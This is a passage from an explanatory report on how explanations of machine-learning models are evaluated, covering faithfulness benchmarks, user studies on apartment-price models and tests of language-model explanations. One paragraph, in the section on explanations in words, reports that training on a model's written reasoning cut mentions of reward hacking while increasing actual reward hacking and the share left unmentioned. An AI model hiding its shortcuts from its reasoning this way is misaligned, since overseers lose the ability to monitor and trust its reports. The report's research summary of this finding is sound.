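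Knowing how a model works doesn't settle what counts as a correct explanation of it. The OpenXAI benchmark tests explanations of logistic regressions, where anyone can read the weights. On a set of credit data, the top features from plain gradients perfectly matched what the benchmark treats as the right answer. SHAP's top features matched only 19.5% of the time, hardly better than the 14.9% for random attributions.

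This result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. The gradient method's perfect scores suggest that the benchmark takes the weights as the right answer, since the gradients are proportional to the weights for these models. SHAP instead measures how much a feature's value moves the prediction away from the average. Suppose each recent credit inquiry adds 0.3 to the log-odds of default, and an applicant has none while the average applicant has two. The weight is 0.3, but the applicant's lack of inquiries lowers the log-odds by 0.6 compared with the average. Both numbers are correct, but the benchmark gives credit only for the weight.

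For most of their tests, Lee and colleagues build small neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network does one thing, much as a unit test checks a single function. In one network, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of another feature, as when a normal temperature means little because the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In another, zero is a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of 0, but some attribution methods treat it as the absence of a feature. In a third, the weight of one feature depends on another, as when salary matters more for younger borrowers.

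These tests are good at finding outright mistakes, and they exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method. They are less useful when a feature's importance is open to interpretation. Two of the nine tests on tabular data have no right answer to compare with, even though the researchers know exactly what the networks compute. A test on a small hand-built network also can't show how a method will perform on a large trained one.

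### Large comparisons

Since no single test is decisive, several groups have run many measures on many models to see where the measures agree. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Meta-Rank. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger one, LATEC, which covers 7,560 combinations of data, models, explanation methods and measures. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods for models that read documents such as forms and receipts.

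| Comparison | Data | Attribution methods | Measures | Top method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Photographs and satellite images | 8 | 1, with two removal orders | Input × gradient |
| Klein and colleagues | Images, 3D scans and 3D point clouds | 17 | 20 | Expected gradients |
| Saifullah and colleagues | Documents | 13 | 17 | Occlusion |

The studies have different winners, even though they tested some of the same methods. Input × gradient won in Meta-Rank but was among the weakest methods on documents. Occlusion won on documents, but in LATEC's tests on ordinary images it came second of 17 methods on one measure of faithfulness and 16th on another.

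Duan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time and counted how often the rankings stayed similar, meaning a rank correlation above 0.8. The rankings stayed similar in 2 of 18 comparisons when the network changed, 5 of 18 when the dataset changed, and none of 9 when the removal order changed. ROAD didn't help in the four cases they checked. Only rankings from different stages of the same training run were consistently similar.

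By contrast, Klein and colleagues' LATEC study reports that rankings usually carry over between datasets and between networks within the same type of data. The two studies used different methods and summarized their results differently, and LATEC's broader set of measures may hide changes that are obvious with only one measure. LATEC's results are also less uniform than its summary suggests. It describes expected gradients as consistently among the best methods for faithfulness, but the method's average rank on point clouds was 8 out of 14.

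The same study tested whether different measures of the same quality agreed on a method's rank more than random rankings would. They usually did for SHAP-based methods, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion and three other methods. A researcher can therefore make one of these four methods look good or bad by choosing which one or two measures to report.

Even measures that agree can all be wrong. LATEC's three measures of complexity, meant to assess how easy a map is to understand, agreed almost completely. But they treat every pixel separately, so they give better scores to a few scattered pixels than to one clear region. Klein and colleagues doubt that people would also favor the scattered pixels, so the measures seem, in the psychologists' terms, reliable but not valid.

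### Which measures agree on documents

Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement than the earlier studies might suggest. Five measures of faithfulness ranked the methods in similar orders:

- area over the perturbation curve;
- area between the curves for removing the most and least important features first;
- faithfulness correlation;
- faithfulness estimation, a related correlation;
- sufficiency.

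Another measure, sensitivity-n, had moderate correlations with these, mostly between 0.5 and 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others, and the researchers judged both unreliable for this purpose. Monotonicity checks whether the model's score changes steadily in one direction as features return in order of importance. The result is either pass or fail, and even a tiny reversal counts as a fail, so nearly every explanation failed. The version of infidelity they used, which adds random noise to the input, gave almost every method the same score.

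This doesn't contradict the proof by Shanklin and colleagues that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each conflict with the others, because conflicts that are possible may still be uncommon. The correlations also compare whole methods across many predictions, so two measures that agree on the best method may still disagree about the explanation for one applicant.

The agreement may arise partly because most of the faithfulness measures replaced features with the same substitute values, which were also used by the attribution methods that needed substitutes. This favors occlusion, which replaces features much as the measures do. The researchers chose the substitutes that reduced the model's performance least, assuming that larger reductions come mostly from unfamiliar inputs. That is reasonable, but a substitute could also have little effect because it leaves information behind,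 as when replacing parts of a photograph with an average color leaves outlines visible.

A high score also doesn't ensure that an explanation is right about the model. Occlusion, attention weights and integrated gradients scored best overall. On one collection of scanned documents, though, attention weights placed up to 80% of the most important features in the image, while integrated gradients placed most of them in the text. An engineer comparing the two couldn't tell whether the model relied more on the image or the text.

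### Checklists, toolkits and official documents

Faithfulness is only one of the qualities that people want in an explanation. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. They organized the qualities that researchers evaluate into twelve properties:

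| Concerns | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | Correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity |
| Presentation | Compactness, composition, confidence |
| User | Context, coherence, controllability |

Correctness is what this report calls faithfulness. Continuity means that similar cases get similar explanations, and contrastivity means that an explanation shows why the model predicted one outcome instead of another. Covariate complexity is about whether the features in the explanation make sense to people. Coherence means that an explanation agrees with what people already believe, which makes it plausible.

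The list is useful for noticing what an evaluation has left out, but it can't be used to give an explanation an overall grade. If a hospital's model relies on a scanner's serial number, a correct explanation will have poor coherence. Someone has to decide which property matters more, and correctness clearly matters more when the goal is to find the fault in the model.

Software makes it easy to compute many of these qualities. Lee and colleagues say Quantus, a widely used toolkit, offers more than 30 measures that researchers can apply to their own data and models. A toolkit lets two research teams run the same code, which removes one source of disagreement. But researchers still have to choose the measure, the substitute for a missing feature and the number of features to remove, and the experiments on saliency maps show that such choices can change which explanation method scores best.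 Toolkit developers also disagree about which measures to include. Agarwal and colleagues criticized Quantus for using outdated measures of stability and for having none that compare explanation quality between groups, such as men and women.

Having many measures to choose from also makes it easier to find a flattering result. Suppose ten methods are equally good and 30 measures rank them independently at random. Each method then has a 96% chance of coming first on at least one measure. Real measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a paper that reports only the measures on which its method came first gives very little evidence that the method is better. Researchers could prevent this by naming their measures and settings before running the comparison.

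Official documents leave most of these choices open. Under NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should understand those reasons, the reasons should accurately reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The third principle amounts to faithfulness, but the document sets no measure or minimum score for it. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods of explanation and gives guidance on when they suit different people's needs. A company could follow such guidance and still choose the measure on which its explanations look best.

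### Features inside a network

Convenient scores can also be a poor guide to useful explanations in research on what happens inside neural networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of a language model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active mainly on legal text. Researchers usually judge these dictionaries by how accurately they reproduce the original activity and how few features they use at once. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders and found that better scores on such measures didn't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. One design did slightly worse on the usual scores but much better at separating one concept from another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect a concept in a model's activity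 and steer the model towards it. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on both tasks, and prompting was the best method for steering.

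## Measuring whether people understand

Leaf counts and faithfulness scores are easy to calculate because nobody has to read the model or the explanation. For the same reason, they aren't enough to establish that anyone understands either one. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by whether they involve people and how realistic the task is.

**Application-grounded evaluation** tests real users on the real task. To find out whether a model helps doctors diagnose a disease, researchers count the errors doctors make when diagnosing with it. Giving the doctors only part of the task shortens the sessions and makes recruiting easier. A useful baseline is how much explanations written by people help with the same task. This level gives the strongest evidence because it directly tests what the system is for, but experts' time is expensive and the result may not carry over to another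 disease.

**Human-grounded evaluation** uses simplified tasks, often with lay people. Researchers can control conditions such as time pressure and recruit more participants for less money. This method suits general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best in a hurry. The simplified task may leave out whatever makes the real one difficult.

**Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses a formal proxy, such as the number of leaves in a tree, instead of experiments with people. It costs very little, and it may be the only option when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. But it shows only that one method beats another on the proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy. Most research on optimal trees and faithfulness uses this kind of evaluation, but there has been little validation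 of the proxies. For leaf counts, the validation comes mainly from surveys of small trees.

To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's performance in the cells. Patterns in the table would show which tasks need similar explanations. Each cell would require an experiment in a real application, so they suggest guessing the patterns first and testing the guesses on simplified tasks. For example, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media might need similar explanations, because both involve a quick decision about a single case.

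### Four things to measure

The following formula predicts the price of an apartment in New York:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Researchers can test whether someone understands this model, or benefits from it, in at least four ways.

| Measure | What the person has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output | Two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet give $1.68 million |
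| Counterfactual simulation | Predict the output after a change, or find a change that gives a chosen output | One bathroom fewer lowers the price by $350,000 |
| Error detection | Notice when the model is wrong | A small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is probably not worth $1.5 million |
| Decision quality | Decide better with the model than without it | Estimate the actual sale price more accurately |

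The two kinds of simulation require knowing only the model, so it doesn't matter whether the prediction is correct. Detecting errors and making good decisions also require knowledge of the world. Someone could do the arithmetic perfectly without noticing that the formula overvalues bathrooms.

Following a model more closely helps only when the model is better than the person's own judgment. A study of reliance therefore needs cases where the model is right and cases where it is badly wrong. It also needs a group that works without the model, to show whether the model helps.

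### The apartment experiments

The formula comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), for which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as an expected one.

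The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups had a model that used either two of those facts or all eight, with its formula either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two models were about equally accurate, and their rounded predictions were the same for every apartment but one, so differences between those four groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

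After ten practice apartments, each participant with a model went through these steps for 12 new ones:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
2. See the model's prediction and rate one's confidence in it.
3. Estimate what the apartment actually sold for.

People who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest error in guessing the model's output, and the difference from the other groups was about 12 times its standard error. But people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. The researchers noticed this only when they explored the data afterwards, though it also appeared in their second experiment.

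The experiment found no evidence that people followed the visible two-feature model more appropriately than the hidden eight-feature one. On the ten ordinary apartments, people's estimates were about as far from the visible model's predictions as from the hidden model's, although people were slightly more confident in the visible model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. People with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model alone, so following it more closely would have helped. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

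People who could see a model's formula were somewhat worse at catching its mistakes. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the models' predictions far too high. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and both models valued it at about $1.5 million. People who could see a formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. Calculated from the test statistics, the gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. An invented apartment has no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates, which supports calling the prediction a mistake.

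The other apartment was real and sold for $649,000, although the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. People who saw a formula stayed about as close to the model's prediction as the others, but their estimates were further from the actual price. People without any model estimated the price more accurately than people with one.

### Why seeing the formula didn't help

New York prices might have confused people who lived elsewhere, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The results were much the same, and the gap on the invented apartment was slightly larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

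In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Describing the hidden model as a human expert made no significant difference either. But this time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as everyone else.

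The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment, and that making their own estimate first had forced them to look at it. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom received a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated predictions than those who didn't, as before. With the warning, there was no detectable difference for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996). For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a smaller difference may have remained (p = 0.10).

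Information overload is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The warning told people exactly what to look at, so it could also have helped if their problem was trusting the visible formula too much. Either explanation leads to similar advice for designers of decision aids. Software could flag unusual cases, ask for the user's own estimate first and show the formula only on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest all three but leave testing them as advice for real decision aids to future work.

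The participants were lay people working with linear models of apartment prices. Doctors who use a short decision tree every day might do better. Participants who saw the two-feature model could also see six facts it ignored, and may have dismissed it as crude because of this.

Being able to read a model also helps people find its flaws, a benefit the experiments relied on but didn't measure. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could read that each bathroom added $350,000. Researchers also caught the pneumonia model's dangerous treatment of asthma by inspecting its parts. A visible formula may therefore help an auditor with time to study it more than a user who has to judge one case after another.

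### Why human and machine scores differ

The eight-feature formula is the eight-feature model itself, so any sound measure of faithfulness should give it a perfect score. Yet the people who saw it were the worst at predicting what the model would do, so a faithful explanation can still contain too much for its readers to use.

The opposite failure is an explanation that is plausible but false. For example, a buyer might be told that the two-feature model valued an apartment at $1.5 million because it is close to the subway, when the model doesn't use distance to the subway.

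A counterfactual simulation test would reveal the flaw in this explanation, because anyone who believed it would wrongly predict that moving the apartment away from the subway lowers the model's predicted price. But simulation scores can also mislead. People who know that large apartments cost more can predict the model's output fairly well without an explanation. Researchers therefore have to compare people who see the explanation with people who see the same cases without it.

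*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which poor explanations persuaded people to accept wrong predictions, and proposes that a model should withhold any prediction it can't explain well. Its program, REX, learns to recognize poor explanations from human judgments combined with scores for faithfulness and stability (whether repeated explanations of the same prediction agree).

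On five datasets with simulated human judgments, REX scored a good explanation above a poor one 67% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. The model's confidence in its prediction was a much worse guide to explanation quality. On a dataset about sleep, confidence was higher for the prediction with the good explanation only 24% of the time, so a system that withholds only uncertain predictions would let through many that have poor explanations.

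REX had an advantage in this test because the researchers defined a good explanation partly by the same faithfulness and stability scores that REX received as inputs. They also collected five human ratings for each of 1,050 explanations, which are a better basis for predicting what people find satisfactory. But their research questions are only about recognizing explanations that people dislike, not about whether people make better decisions without them.

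### Explanations in words

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. These free-text explanations are easy to read but hard to check, because they don't score each feature or name a fixed set of features to remove. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) compared two ways of measuring how faithful such explanations are. Four language models explained their own answers to six sets of questions, on subjects such as common sense, sarcasm and arithmetic.

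The first measure is the average of three scores:

- The model writes questions based on its explanation, and the score is the share that it says the explanation can answer.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. The score is 1 if it then changes its own answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- The model names the five most important words, which the researchers delete. The score is higher if the model then recognizes that it lacks the information to answer.

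The second measure uses only a version of the rewriting test. The model edits the explanation as little as possible to make it support another answer, then answers the original question given the edited text. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

The two measures disagreed on 50.4% of explanations, averaged over all the models and question sets. On the common-sense questions, they disagreed on an average of 150 of 310, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. When they disagreed on arithmetic, the first measure nearly always rated the explanation faithful and the second did not. On questions about causes, the reverse was more common.

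The cutoff accounts for some of this disagreement, and a different cutoff would have given a different rate. The first measure gives a score between 0 and 1, and Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if its score was at or above the 75th percentile for its model and question set. Far more than a quarter of explanations could pass. For one model's arithmetic explanations, 158 of 250 passed the first measure and failed the second, so at least 63% had reached the cutoff, presumably because many scores were tied.

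A more basic problem is that the rewriting tests check whether the model's answer changes to match an edited explanation. A model that bases its answers on whatever text it was just given will change its answer, even if the original explanation had nothing to do with how it produced the first one. The researchers acknowledge that neither measure directly shows how the model reached an answer.

The choice of measure had large practical effects. The researchers put six solved examples with explanations in each prompt, and tested whether a model answered better when they chose the explanations each measure rated most faithful. On arithmetic, Mistral-7B was right 48.7% of the time with randomly chosen examples, 43.0% with examples chosen using the first measure and only 8.2% with examples chosen using the second. A larger model, Llama-70B, improved from 55% to at least 90% with either measure.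 These results show which explanations help a language model, and the same explanations may not help a person.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative about what a model does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to score well) became 61% less frequent, but signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of these shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

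### A language model in place of a person

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers have a language model read the explanation and make the predictions instead. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark on this idea using Crafter, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three programs to play it with different rewards, so that one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about the programs' behavior in particular situations, such as why a program is collecting wood.

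The test of an explanation is a form of counterfactual simulation:

1. A language model, the evaluator, reads the situation, the question and the explanation.
2. It writes five predictions. Each consists of a change to the situation and the action that the program should then take if the explanation is right.
3. Software makes each change and runs the game-playing program.
4. The explanation's score is the share of the five predictions that come true.

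The researchers used the benchmark to test FAX, their own method for writing explanations. FAX splits a draft into claims, tests doubtful ones by changing the situation and running the program, and removes or rewrites those that fail. The explanation tools in the table are programs such as SHAP. The evaluator also rated fluency.

| How the explanation was produced | Correct predictions | Fluency |
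|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Fixed sequence of steps, no checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Same steps, with a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX, which tests individual claims | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language models' explanations were all fluent, but only those from FAX led to correct predictions much more often than the raw output did. The gain came from testing claims on the program itself; asking the language model to reconsider its draft made almost no difference.

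The strongest argument for using a language model here is that it makes predictions, which can be checked by running the game-playing program. The model doesn't judge whether an explanation is right, so a fluent but false explanation doesn't score better for its style. Repeating the test also takes little human work. Each method was tested on 615 predictions, five for each of 41 questions in each of three runs, which would take people many hours.

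The first objection is that Kim and colleagues ran no human study, which they say is needed to confirm that better scores mean better human understanding. The apartment experiments give a reason for doubt, because people did badly with eight coefficients, while a language model may have no trouble with an explanation that would overwhelm a person.

The scores also depend on the evaluator. FAX scored 0.46 with the main evaluator and 0.40 in a repeat, but 0.28 with a smaller model from the same family. FAX came first each time, so its first place is more trustworthy than its exact scores.

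An evaluator's prior knowledge can inflate the scores as well. The researchers ran a similar test on models trained on three well-known datasets, including COMPAS, where random guessing would score 0.5. Explanations by a language model that had no access to the models scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70. The language model could apparently guess how any sensible model would treat a defendant with many prior offenses. When the researchers removed each model's most important feature and retrained it, the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX's stayed at about 0.7. They gave the game-playing programs unusual goals partly to avoid this problem.

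The benchmark may also favor FAX. The evaluator bases its predictions on each explanation's claims, so an explanation with a few simple claims can get an easier test. FAX also checks its claims by the same procedure the benchmark uses to score them. If an explanation reports what happened after a particular change, the evaluator can repeat that result as a prediction. The researchers gave such copied predictions less weight in the tests on the three datasets, but they describe no similar correction for the game.

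In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this is a functionally-grounded test that imitates a human-grounded one, so, like any other proxy, it needs validation. Researchers could have people predict what the program will do, using a sample of the same explanations and changed situations. If the explanations that help the language model also help people, the model could do most of the later testing. If they don't, its scores would still help developers find false claims but would not be evidence that people understand.
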